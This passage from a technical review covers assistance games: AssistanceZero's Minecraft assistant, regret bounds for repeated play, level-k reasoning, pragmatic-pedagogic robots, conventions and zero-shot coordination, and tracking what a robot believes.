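The Boltzmann model built more than three times as much of the house as real people did in the first three minutes, and was by far the worst at predicting their actions. Part of the problem may be how PPO approximates Boltzmann choice, but the perfectly rational builder also behaved very differently from people. The imitation model predicted single actions well, but small errors accumulated until the simulated builder fell behind real people. piKL predicted actions almost as well as imitation did and built at a human pace.

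Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with all eight simulated humans. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising human models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best. The researchers used a piKL model for the remaining tests.

### Results with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a comparison assistant using methods similar to those for language models. It first learned to predict the actions of simulated builders without seeing the design, then to imitate the experienced human helper. A piKL human needed 245 block actions to build alone, 241 with the comparison assistant and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant. The comparison assistant had only nine recorded sessions of the helper to imitate, so it might have done better with more data. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because people would struggle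 to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the rival, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an experienced human helper. They knew nothing about the assistants they were working with. They rated the rival's helpfulness 1.7 out of five, the AssistanceZero assistant's 3.1 and the human helper's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

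This is much better evidence than a simulation in which both players have the right model of each other. It shows that an assistant trained on simulated people can help real people whose goals it has to guess. However, sixteen people is a small group, and they had a clear design to follow throughout, which someone planning a real house often lacks.

### How much teaching survives at this scale

AssistanceZero leaves out almost everything that produces teaching in the small kitchens. Its assistant responds to a fixed human model, and the method does not compute an equilibrium. In the formal model, the human's choice depends on the current building and the house she wants, but not on what the assistant believes. The trained human models also use earlier moves, so they can copy any teaching the five recorded players did, but they do not calculate what the assistant would learn from the placement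 of a block.

The recordings suggest there wasn't much teaching to copy. A model trained only on people building alone predicted the sessions with a helper almost as well as a model trained on sessions with a helper, with an error of 2.15 compared with 2.06. It should have done badly if people had built very differently to inform the helper. The data cover only five people and nine sessions of each kind, so they can't rule out occasional teaching, but a large change in behaviour seems unlikely.

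People in the study were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one example, it builds the walls too high, the human breaks one block, and the assistant removes the others. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as understanding pragmatic communication. But a human who wasn't trying to teach the assistant would break that block too, because it is in the wrong place and removing it earns a point. To remove the rest, the assistant only needs to have learned that walls usually have an even height. The example therefore shows that the assistant infers goals from actions, but not that it interprets the human's actions as teaching.

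Teaching may also matter less in this game than in a kitchen, where a literal cook's steps often fit several dishes. Building a house takes many blocks, and each one the builder places reveals part of the design.

### Learning a code by playing repeatedly

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee that the human and the assistant will do well together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a simpler game, in which a single round is played many times. In each round the human sees her current preference, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive a score between 0 and 1. Seeing the score helps the assistant considerably, whereas the robots in the kitchens learn only from the human's actions.

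The measure of success is assistance regret:

α · (total score of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total score of the two learners).

The best fixed pair is the one that would have scored highest over the whole sequence of preferences. The guarantee mentioned earlier is that, for α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), the average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below.

Finding the best pair of policies by brute force is impractical because, with N preferences, Mᴴ human actions and Mᴬ assistant actions, there are Mᴴ^N · Mᴬ^Mᴴ pairs. The first factor is the number of decision rules from the 2016 reduction, and it can be removed in the same way as in the update by Malik and colleagues. If the assistant's response to every human action is fixed, the human's best action for each preference is easy to compute. The search then only has to cover the Mᴬ^Mᴴ ways of choosing one response for each human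 action.

That choice is still hard. One example is a communication game, in which the human's action affects the score only through what it tells the assistant. Suppose a cook has two signals and six equally likely requests, and her helper can bring one of three trays. Tray A suits requests 1, 2, 4 and 5, tray B suits 1, 2 and 3, and tray C suits 4, 5 and 6. They must decide which tray each signal calls for. If they start with the most useful tray, A, adding either of the others covers only one more request, for a total of five, whereas trays B and C together cover all six.

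With many trays and signals, this is the maximum coverage problem from computer science. The 63 per cent limit mentioned earlier comes from that problem, and it applies to assistance games because communication games are a kind of assistance game. The algorithm reaches the limit by first allowing fractional choices, such as half of one tray and half of another, which makes the problem much easier. It then randomly rounds the fractions to whole choices in a way that keeps at least 63 per cent of the value on average.

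### What the human has to do

In the scheme of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human runs this algorithm on her past preferences. It produces a code for her actions, which she follows, and a matching set of responses for the assistant. The assistant doesn't know the code, so it learns separately for each of her actions which response scores best. Whenever she changes the code, the assistant has to relearn its responses, so her algorithm is designed to change the code rarely.

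Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The pair must therefore play 16 times as many rounds to halve the bound on average regret, or 4 times as many if they share a code book beforehand.

The code book requires odd behaviour from the human, who must sometimes ignore what she wants and use her actions to send messages. Before play begins, she and the assistant agree on a random string of actions that means "I am about to change the code". When her algorithm changes the code, she performs the whole string and then spells out the assistant's new policy in further actions. If each player has four actions and they play a million rounds, the announcement takes 20 actions and the policy takes 4.

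The human in this model remembers all her past preferences, solves a large optimisation problem and carries out the result without mistakes, so she is no longer boundedly rational. Her preferences also can't depend on how earlier rounds went. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this condition matters, using a communication game with three preferences and two signals. An opponent who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can hold the human and assistant to an average score of one half, while the best fixed pair of strategies would have scored at least two thirds. A user who keeps asking for whatever the assistant got wrong last time might behave a little like that opponent.

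The assistant's side of the scheme is much less demanding. The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the scores, and its learning guarantee holds even if the human does not follow the algorithm. If a cook always starts with tomatoes for soup and bread for salad, her helper would, in the long run, respond to her habit about as well as any fixed set of responses could. This holds even if she sometimes slips, although slips would lower the score. She would lose the 63 per cent guarantee, because her habit may be a poor code, and she would have to tell the helper after every meal how good it was.

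## Reasoning a fixed number of steps about the other player

Fisac and colleagues avoid the regress of beliefs about beliefs by looking for a fixed point. Another option is to stop reasoning about the other player after a few steps. Economists have modelled people this way since the 1990s, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the same idea to solve some assistance games with very little computation.

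### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard example is the beauty contest, named after economist John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. In the laboratory version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. But when people play, the group average is usually between 20 and 35, and it approaches 0 only if the same group plays repeatedly.

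Level-k reasoning explains this by assuming that each player reasons a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player best responds to level 0 and guesses 33. A level-2 player best responds to level 1 and guesses 22.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what players believe about each other. Someone who thinks k steps assumes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels:

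g_k(h) = f(h) / Σ_{l<k} f(l), for h < k.

Here f(h) is the share of the population that thinks h steps, and g_k(h) is what a k-step player believes that share to be. She knows the relative proportions of players who think fewer than k steps but ignores everyone who thinks k or more. The population shares follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, where τ is the average number of steps.

With τ = 1.5, for example, 22 per cent of players choose at random, 33 per cent think one step, 25 per cent think two and the rest think three or more. A two-step player believes that 40 per cent of the others choose at random and 60 per cent think one step, so she expects an average of 40 and guesses 27. The average guess across all players is about 33.5.

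In 60 games of other kinds, the median estimate of τ was 1.55, and half of the estimates were between 0.98 and 2.21. Training affects the estimate. In beauty contests, it was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.6 for American high school students and 3.7 for game theorists. In signalling games, which include assistance games, one player has private information and the other has to infer it from her actions. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data from signalling games in which the estimates were below 1, possibly because such inferences use up working memory.

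### Mistaken beliefs and noisy choices

In a cognitive hierarchy, limited depth gives players above level 0 wrong beliefs about each other, but they still choose the best action given those beliefs. This differs from the noise in a quantal response equilibrium, where players have correct beliefs about each other but don't always choose the best action.

The two models therefore predict different responses to a larger prize. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on a Boltzmann player as multiplying β by ten, so she makes fewer mistakes. A level-1 player in the beauty contest guesses 33 whatever the prize, because her best response stays the same. She would have to reason more steps to do better, and people may do so when the prize is larger. Camerer and colleagues estimated about twice as many steps when the prize was four dollars instead of one, though only 14 people played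 for the larger prize.

The difference between noisy choices and limited reasoning also matters for a robot that learns by watching a human. Noise makes each action weaker evidence of what the human wants, but a human who stops reasoning too early may act consistently in a way that the robot misinterprets.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared five behavioural models on ten sets of experimental data, testing them on choices not used to fit them. Quantal level-k, in which players think a limited number of steps and also choose noisily, predicted best. This suggests that people have both limits and that the two are separate. The paper also estimated the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model at only 0.51 to 0.59. This probably understates how many steps people think, because the model has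 no noise above level 0 and so can only treat careless players as people who don't think at all.

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) supports this interpretation with a much larger study. It covers 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. Models were scored on a scale where random guessing gets 0 per cent and a neural network trained on the data gets 100 per cent. Ordinary equilibrium scored 24 per cent. A model with one step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion scored 82 per cent, and one with two steps and an amount of noise that depended on the game scored 96 per cent. Also letting the number of steps vary between games added only one percentage point.

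People do worse when they have to draw conclusions from someone else's inaction. In the dirty faces game, each of two players can see the other's face but not her own. They are told that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face knows that hers is dirty and should say so. If both faces are dirty, neither player can be sure in the first round, but each should infer from the other's silence that her own face is dirty. A pragmatic robot makes the same kind of inference when a cook waits instead of adding spinach.

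Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reviews two experiments with such games in which about half of the participants could not reason even two steps. In another experiment, people still failed when their partners were fully rational computer players, so doubts about the partner's rationality don't fully explain the failures. Lin fitted a cognitive hierarchy model and a quantal response model to one of the data sets, and neither fit significantly better than the other, so it remains unclear whether limited depth of reasoning or noisy choice is responsible.

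### From a solitary human to a pragmatic robot

Any model of this type has to specify what level 0 does, and the predictions for every higher level depend on that choice, as *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) explains. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with a literal human rather than a random one, and define three more players at higher levels.

| Player | Assumption about the other player | Behaviour |
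|---|---|---|
| H0, literal human | She is working alone | Boltzmann choice with coefficient βᴴ |
| R1, literal robot | The human is H0 | Updates its belief by Bayes' rule, then makes a Boltzmann choice with coefficient βᴿ |
| H2, pedagogic human | The robot is R1 | Boltzmann choice with coefficient βᴴ, allowing for R1's response |
| R3, pragmatic robot | The human is H2 | Updates its belief by Bayes' rule, then takes the best action |

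Only R3 operates, and it simulates the other three to interpret what the real human does. The human moves first, so R3 can use her signal in the same turn.

H2 values an action by averaging over R1's possible responses:

Q_H2(s, b, aᴴ; θ) = Σ_aᴿ π_R1(aᴿ | s, b⁺, aᴴ) · Q_O(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here b⁺ is R1's belief after it sees her action, and Q_O is the value of the two actions if the robot knows the objective from the next turn on. This assumption is usually too optimistic, because one action seldom removes all doubt. But it makes the calculation much easier, since no one has to plan for the beliefs the robot might hold later.

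### Why the literal robot stays uncertain

The limit that trapped the soup cook in the one-turn kitchen follows directly from Bayes' rule and applies to any number of objectives.

Suppose that H0 never makes a mistake and chooses at random between equally good actions. If objective θ has n(θ) best actions, she takes each with probability 1/n(θ). When R1 sees one of them, its belief becomes

b⁺(θ) = [b(θ)/n(θ)] / Σ_θ′ [b(θ′)/n(θ′)],

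where the sum covers every objective for which that action is a best one. If there is at least one such objective besides θ, and R1 thought it possible to begin with, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the belief stays below 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

If the human's action is a best one for every objective, and every objective has the same number of best actions, R1's belief doesn't change. For example, R1 learns nothing when the human places the first block in the building task, because every shape has to start with a block.

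### Two shapes from four blocks

In that task, the human has placed the first block and the robot has put a second on top. They now add one block each. Shape A needs both remaining blocks on the side, while shape B needs one on the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the pair a point and each incorrect one loses them a point. The two reward matrices, with the human's choice in the rows and the robot's in the columns, are

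| Human's block | A: robot adds to the side | A: robot adds to the top | B: robot adds to the side | B: robot adds to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Top | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 on shape A. A literal human who wants A always adds to the side, and one who wants B is equally likely to add to the side or the top. When R1 sees a block on the side, its belief in A rises to

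0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2) = 1/3.

It then expects 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67 points from adding another block to the side and 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 from adding one to the top, so it prefers the top. If it sees a block on top, it is certain that she wants B, so it prefers the side. Either way, the pair build shape B.

If R1 always took the action it preferred, H2 would have no reason to signal, because she would score 0 with either action if she wanted A and 2 with either if she wanted B. She signals only because R1 is noisy. With βᴿ = 1, after seeing a block on the side, R1 acts against its preference and adds to the side 34 per cent of the time. After seeing a block on top, it prefers the right response more strongly and makes the wrong one only 12 per cent of the time.

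| She wants | Value of adding to the side | Value of adding to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 |
| Shape B | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

H2 therefore adds to the side if she wants A and to the top if she wants B. As βᴴ grows, she does this more reliably, and the probability R3 assigns to A after seeing a block on the side approaches 1. R3 then adds another block to the side, and the pair complete shape A. In the limit of a perfectly rational H2, this works for any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

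### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit where βᴴ and βᴿ both go to infinity, R3 and H2 reach an optimal pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium if the game meets two conditions.

1. The signals are disjoint. None of H2's best actions for one objective is also a best action for another.
2. The signals cost nothing. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the objective all along. The paper writes this maximum as V_O(s; θ).

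A perfectly rational H2 with objective θ always takes one of the best actions for θ. Because no other objective would lead her to take that action, R3's belief in θ rises to 1, and R3 then responds as a fully informed robot would. Revealing θ this way does not reduce their reward, so the pair earn V_O(s; θ) for every θ. No pair can do better than one in which the robot already knows the objective, so these strategies are optimal. They are also in equilibrium, because an optimal pair of strategies in a common-payoff game always is.

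In the block example, V_O is 2 for both shapes, and the pair earn it. Further rounds of reasoning would add nothing.

The conditions exclude many games. Disjoint signals require at least as many human actions as objectives, so a cook with four possible actions can signal at most four recipes in one turn. No single action could identify the design in the Minecraft game, which has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The second condition fails in the paperclip example, where the human with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 in her own round to inform the robot.

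Step-by-step reasoning can also miss a code that would work. In the earlier two-dish example, a literal cook is equally likely to start with tomatoes or bread, whichever dish she wants. R1 therefore learns nothing from her first move and responds the same way to both, so H2 is indifferent between them. The code "tomatoes for soup, bread for salad" would have no downside and would remove all doubt about the dish, but nothing in the literal cook's behaviour favours it over its reverse.

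### The algorithm

The paper's algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions and finds the signals at the same time.

1. Compute what a perfectly rational H0 would do for each objective.
2. For each human action, compute R1's belief and its noisy response, and from these the value of the action to H2.
3. For each objective, list H2's best actions. Stop if another objective has already claimed one of them, or if one of them would make V_O unattainable.
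4. If every objective passes, return the list. The robot then looks up the human's action, reads off her objective and responds as if it had known it from the start.

The running time is proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|. With four recipes and four actions for each player, there are 64 combinations, whereas the 2016 reduction would have 1,024 possible actions at each step. The count excludes computing the long-term values that the algorithm uses, but these come from ordinary planning problems in which the objective is known.

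### A more reliable robot can weaken the signal

Real people have a finite β, so the result depends on how noisy H2 expects R1 to be. The table shows the block example with a starting probability of 0.2 on shape A. As in the paper, R1 expects a perfect literal human. The fourth column assumes βᴴ is 5.

| βᴿ | Gain from adding to the side if she wants A | Gain from adding to the top if she wants B | R3's belief in A after a block on the side | βᴴ needed for that belief to pass 1/2 |
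|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 545 |

At βᴿ = 10, R1 almost never adds to the side after seeing a block there. H2 therefore gains only 0.003 points from the right signal, so at βᴴ = 5 she chooses almost at random. R3 accounts for this and learns almost nothing from her choice. Its belief in A stays at 0.20, below the literal robot's 0.33. It then gives R1's preferred response to each action, so further rounds of reasoning would not help either.

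For large βᴿ, the gain from signalling is about 2e^(−κβᴿ), where κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b) and b is the starting probability of shape A. At b = 0.2, κ is 2/3, so the gain roughly halves each time βᴿ rises by one. The theorem still holds in the limit because a perfectly rational human acts on any gain, but βᴴ has to grow exponentially with βᴿ. The problem disappears if b is above 1/3, since even the literal robot then responds to a block on the side by adding another.

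A very noisy R1 also weakens the signal, but for a different reason. At βᴿ = 0.1, R1's response hardly depends on what it has seen, so a human who wants B gains little by signaling her preference clearly.

The equilibrium is much more robust to human error than the reasoning that leads to it. Once R3 responds correctly to her signals, the human loses 2 points if she sends the wrong one. At βᴴ = 5, a human who understood this would make that mistake about once in 22,000 turns. However, R3 expects her to be thinking about R1 rather than R3.

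Lazarski and Fernández Fisac set βᴿ to 1 when they simulated the pragmatic robot's belief at different starting probabilities, which is close to the most favourable value in the table. A designer is free to choose that value, but βᴿ represents how reliable the human thinks a literal robot would be. Someone who expects a robot to act consistently on what it believes would assume a much higher βᴿ.

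The block task is the paper's only test, and no people took part. It is also unusually easy because both shapes need at least one more block on the side and R3 always puts one there. A robot that made no inferences and always added to the side would do just as well, provided the human knew it would do that. The robot helps her in this example by leaving the deciding block to her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot corrigible in this sense, which is narrower than a willingness to be switched off, and argue that it gives her more control even if their model of her is wrong.

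The paper leaves open what the robot should do when an action is H2's best choice for several objectives. The robot could then rule out only some objectives, and would need a procedure that runs over several turns.

### Whether people take the second step

R3 also relies on people behaving like H2, who thinks two steps beyond someone working alone. In the cognitive hierarchy model, 44 per cent of people think two or more steps if the average is 1.5 steps, but only 11 per cent do if it is 0.55. These percentages don't apply directly to H2, because steps in that model start from random behaviour, whereas H0 already pursues a goal sensibly.

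Language experiments suggest that people are better at sending informative signals than at interpreting them. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* finds that speakers tend to choose the more informative word, as the rational speech act model predicts. But a simple combination of the word's literal meaning and the prior fits listeners' answers at least as well as the full model does. This asymmetry suits an assistance game, where the robot does most of the interpreting.

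People also seem to differ in how deeply they reason. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, found that a model that let depth of reasoning vary between people predicted their data better than one that treated everyone alike. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, their 51 listeners chose correctly 77 per cent of the time when the inference was simple and 57 per cent when it was complex. Most were consistent within each type of question, either guessing at random or choosing correctly at least three times in four.

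The closest test of costless signalling is an experiment in *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). Eighty pairs of people moved coloured blocks between rooms on a screen. One person in each pair, the principal, had a secret goal from a list of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other person could help or pass, and the principals had no instructions to teach.

Two opening moves could bring the principal equally close to the goal but reveal different amounts about what that goal was. In one layout, moving an uncovered blue block to room C fitted six of the possible goals, while moving a green block off a blue one fitted twelve. Among the first moves that made progress, principals chose ones that fitted significantly fewer goals than a random choice would have. Helpers passed on more than 40 per cent of their first turns and less often after that, which suggests they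 were waiting for more evidence.

The principals' choices match what H2 would do, but a principal who never thought about the helper might well make the same ones. Moving a blue block to room C is the obvious first step for someone who wants the blue blocks there, whereas clearing a green block out of the way takes some planning.

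## What the human and the robot must already share

In Kumar and Steyvers's experiment, players could interpret each move from the task itself. Moving a blue block to room C suggests a goal involving blue blocks or room C, and two strangers can work that out. A button or a flashing light has no such connection to a goal, so it is useless until both players take it to mean the same thing. The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium assumes that the players already agree on what signals mean, that the human knows what the robot believes, and that both can see the state of the world.

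### Red and blue buttons

Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose she is equally likely to want either object, the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, pressing a button carries no penalty, and β is 2.

If the robot picks up the object that matches the button she presses, the button for the object she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth nothing. She therefore presses the button for the object she wants with probability 1/(1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88. When the robot sees her press red, its belief that she wants the red object rises to 0.88, so it picks up the red object as she expected, and the two strategies are consistent.

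They are just as consistent if the robot picks up the blue object when she presses red and the red object when she presses blue. She then presses red when she wants blue, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

The robot might also pick up the red object whatever she does. The buttons then make no difference to her, so she presses each half the time. The robot learns nothing from a press. Its belief stays at one half, so the red object is as good a choice as the blue one.

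| Robot's response | Chance that she presses red when she wants red | Robot's belief that she wants red after she presses red | Right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object | 0.88 | 0.88 | 88% |
| Opposite object | 0.12 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Always red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

All three satisfy the equilibrium equations. The last is fragile, because if she favoured the matching button even slightly, the robot would do better by responding to her presses. It is more stable when she wants one object more often than the other. If she wants red 60 per cent of the time, the robot should keep bringing red unless she presses the matching button more than 60 per cent of the time.

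The first two are conventions, and it doesn't matter which one the players use as long as they use the same one. If the human expects the matching object and the robot brings the opposite one, she gets what she wants only 12 per cent of the time, while the robot is 88 per cent sure it has understood her. A more reliable human does even worse, getting the right object less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 5. If each player picked a convention by tossing a coin, they would succeed half the time on average, no better than if the robot ignored the buttons.

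A robot that represented its uncertainty about the convention could learn it from the results. Suppose it starts by giving the two conventions equal odds. It can't infer what the human wants from her first press. But if she presses red, and the robot brings the red object and scores nothing, she must have wanted blue, and the robot's belief in the opposite convention rises to 0.88. A second such result raises it to 0.98. Learning would take longer with ten objects. The assistant in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues sees only the score of the response it gave, so a zero would rule out one object and leave nine.

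### Focal points

Most people would expect the red button to bring the red object. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out to all of them, even though others would work equally well. In his best-known example, two friends lose each other in New York and each has to guess where the other will go. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the example of choosing noon as a time to meet. Fisac and colleagues expect robots that work with people to need some account of focal points, but their equations don't include one.

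Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that literal behaviour, meaning what a human would do if she were working alone, can serve as the players' shared idea of what stands out. This is how a block on the side came to mean shape A in their building task.

The buttons are a harder case because, as in the two-dish example, a human working alone has no reason to prefer either signal, so the method finds no convention. This changes if the designer assumes that she presses the matching button 55 per cent of the time out of habit. A literal robot that sees her press red then gives the red object a probability of 0.55 and, if it takes the better action, picks that object up. A pedagogic human who expects this response gains a full point by pressing the matching button, so at β = 2 she presses it 88 per cent of the time. The small assumed habit is therefore enough to determine the convention, and a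 habit in the other direction would have produced the opposite one.

The literal robot in their method is noisy, which weakens the effect. When βᴿ is 1, it brings the matching object only 52.5 per cent of the time, and the pedagogic human then presses the matching button 52.5 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot would still choose the right convention, but with very little confidence.

The block task also makes the choice easier than it looks, because the reverse code there would never complete shape A. With the buttons, both codes are equally good, so the choice between them depends entirely on the assumed habit. Only evidence about people can show whether they have that habit, because it can't be derived from the game.

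### Partners who have never met

Research on zero-shot coordination deals with the same problem. Researchers try to train agents that can cooperate with partners they have never practiced with. The usual training method is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Copies trained together can settle on any convention that works, and a separately trained agent may settle on a different one.

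Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play agree on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 with each other, but separately trained agents usually choose different levers. If both strangers pick a 1-point lever at random, their expected score is only 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that two strangers can both identify.

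Other-play finds this lever by relabelling the game at random during training. It looks for the policy that maximises

E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the pair's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels does badly on this measure, because the partner may have the labels the other way round.

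The method would treat the two buttons' labels, "red" and "blue", as arbitrary, so any code that tells them apart would succeed half the time on average. Suppose the human can also wait, which reduces the payoff by 0.1, and she wants the red object 60 per cent of the time. A perfectly rational pair trained this way would agree that pressing either button means red and waiting means blue. Their average payoff would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. That is excellent for two machines that share no labels, but a person would press the blue button when she wanted the blue object.

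Hu and colleagues distinguish their method from focal points, which usually depend on labels that mean something to both players. Their method is for players who have no such labels in common. In preliminary tests with the cooperative card game Hanabi, their agents scored higher with human partners than the best self-play agents did. Avoiding arbitrary conventions seems to help an agent cooperate with people, although it doesn't teach the agent the conventions people use.

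*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) names training with a wide variety of partners as the other common approach. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues create this variety by blocking some of a game's states, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner. They report strong results with both human partners and unfamiliar agents.

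Training with varied partners helps the robot use the buttons only if the mix of partners resembles real people. If half the training partners expect the matching object and half expect the opposite one, the robot learns to ignore the buttons. If 95 per cent expect the matching object, a robot that follows the majority brings the right object 84 per cent of the time at β = 2, close to the 88 per cent it would achieve if it knew each partner's convention.

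Some researchers have used human behaviour more directly. Hu and colleagues cite work that uses a small sample of a group's behaviour to steer self-play towards the group's existing convention, and other work that trains an agent to respond to a model of people built from data. Laidlaw and colleagues used the second approach for their Minecraft assistant.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Schelling's idea. People often coordinate by looking at the same thing, so the method encourages agents to focus their visual attention on objects that stand out in the scene. A new partner can see those objects even if it doesn't know the conventions that agents settled on in training. The method improved coordination with unknown partners in experiments. It would help a robot that works with people to the extent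 that the same objects stand out to both.

### Keeping track of what the robot believes

Even with a shared convention, the human needs to know what the robot currently believes. In the one-turn kitchen, the cook waited to show that she wanted soup. At β = 2, this works if the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 on soup, but not if it starts with 0.05. If the cook thinks the robot's starting probability is 0.2 when it is 0.05, she will wait, expecting soup, and get salad.

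Fisac and colleagues treat such errors as noise. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the simulated human an explicit estimate of the robot's belief. She updates this estimate as she watches the robot, using a particle filter, a standard technique for tracking something hidden by keeping many guesses about it.

1. The human starts with 100 guesses about the robot's belief, drawn at random.
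2. After each turn, she updates every guess as the robot would have updated its belief on seeing her action.
3. She weights each guess by the probability that a robot with that belief would have acted as the robot did.
4. She copies guesses with high weights and drops those with low weights, keeping the total at 100.

Suppose she has only four guesses about the probability the robot gives to soup: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The robot then purées the tomatoes, which it would do only if it thought soup more likely than salad. She gives the first two guesses a weight of zero and copies the other two, which raises her average estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. But a robot that always takes the best action would purée the tomatoes whether its belief was 0.51 or 0.99, so she can't tell whether it is barely persuaded or almost certain.

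The robot's calculation is less realistic. To interpret her action, it would need to know what she thinks it believes. Li and colleagues have it use its actual belief instead, reasoning that the two will eventually be the same. The robot therefore still assumes that she knows what it believes, as it did in the 2017 model, and it may misread her until her estimate of its belief is accurate. For example, if she repeats a signal because she thinks the robot missed it the first time, the robot will interpret the repetition as if she knew it had received the first signal.

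Li and colleagues tested their method in a kitchen and on a grid, with a simulated human whose β was 1. They compared it with three others, including a version of the method by Malik and colleagues that models a noisy human but not her estimate of the robot's belief. With the new method, the robot inferred the objective most accurately in both settings and earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens, which had eight or ten recipes. Some of this lead may come from differences in the simulated human's behavior, because she chose her actions without taking the robot's into account when a method did not model the two players' actions jointly.

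A separate test varied β over 500 steps in the kitchen. The robot started with equal probabilities on all objectives, and the human started with a random estimate of the robot's belief, so that the two would not agree at first.

| β | When her estimate matched the robot's belief | What the robot learned about her objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | Its belief kept oscillating |
| 1 | About step 260 | Its belief settled |
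| 5 | About step 140 | It gave the true objective more probability than at β = 10 |
| 10 | About step 80 | It gave the true objective less probability than at β = 5 |

Her estimate can be accurate while the robot is wrong about her objective, since she may know perfectly well that it has misunderstood her. For the robot to learn the objective, she has to keep choosing actions that distinguish it from the alternatives. In mathematical terms, the sum

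Σₜ log[ πᴴ(aₜᴴ | θ̂) / πᴴ(aₜᴴ | θ) ]

must grow without limit for every wrong objective θ, where θ̂ is the true one. Each term is the evidence that one action provides. If an action adds 0.1 on average, a robot that starts with even odds between two objectives needs about 46 actions to become 99 per cent sure.

The result at β = 10 is odd because in the kitchen experiments of Fisac and colleagues, a more rational human was always better for the pair. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational humans are worse at choosing actions that teach, but in the theory such a human teaches whenever doing so increases the pair's expected reward. Another possible cause is the robot's mistaken assumption about what the human knows. At β = 10, the robot draws extreme conclusions from each action, so any error in interpreting her does more damage. The difference could also be due to chance, because Li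 and colleagues ran each experiment only ten times.

No people took part. Even at β = 10, the simulated human needed about 80 steps to find out what the robot believed, which is discouraging because most meals end well before that. A robot could shorten the process by showing or telling her what it thinks she wants.

### When they see different things

The assistance games described so far also assume that both players see everything except the objective. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), removes this assumption. A partially observable assistance game adds a set of possible observations for each player and a function

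O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ),

which gives the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ once their actions have led to state s′. Each player may now know things that the other doesn't, and the assistant's actions can change what the human sees.

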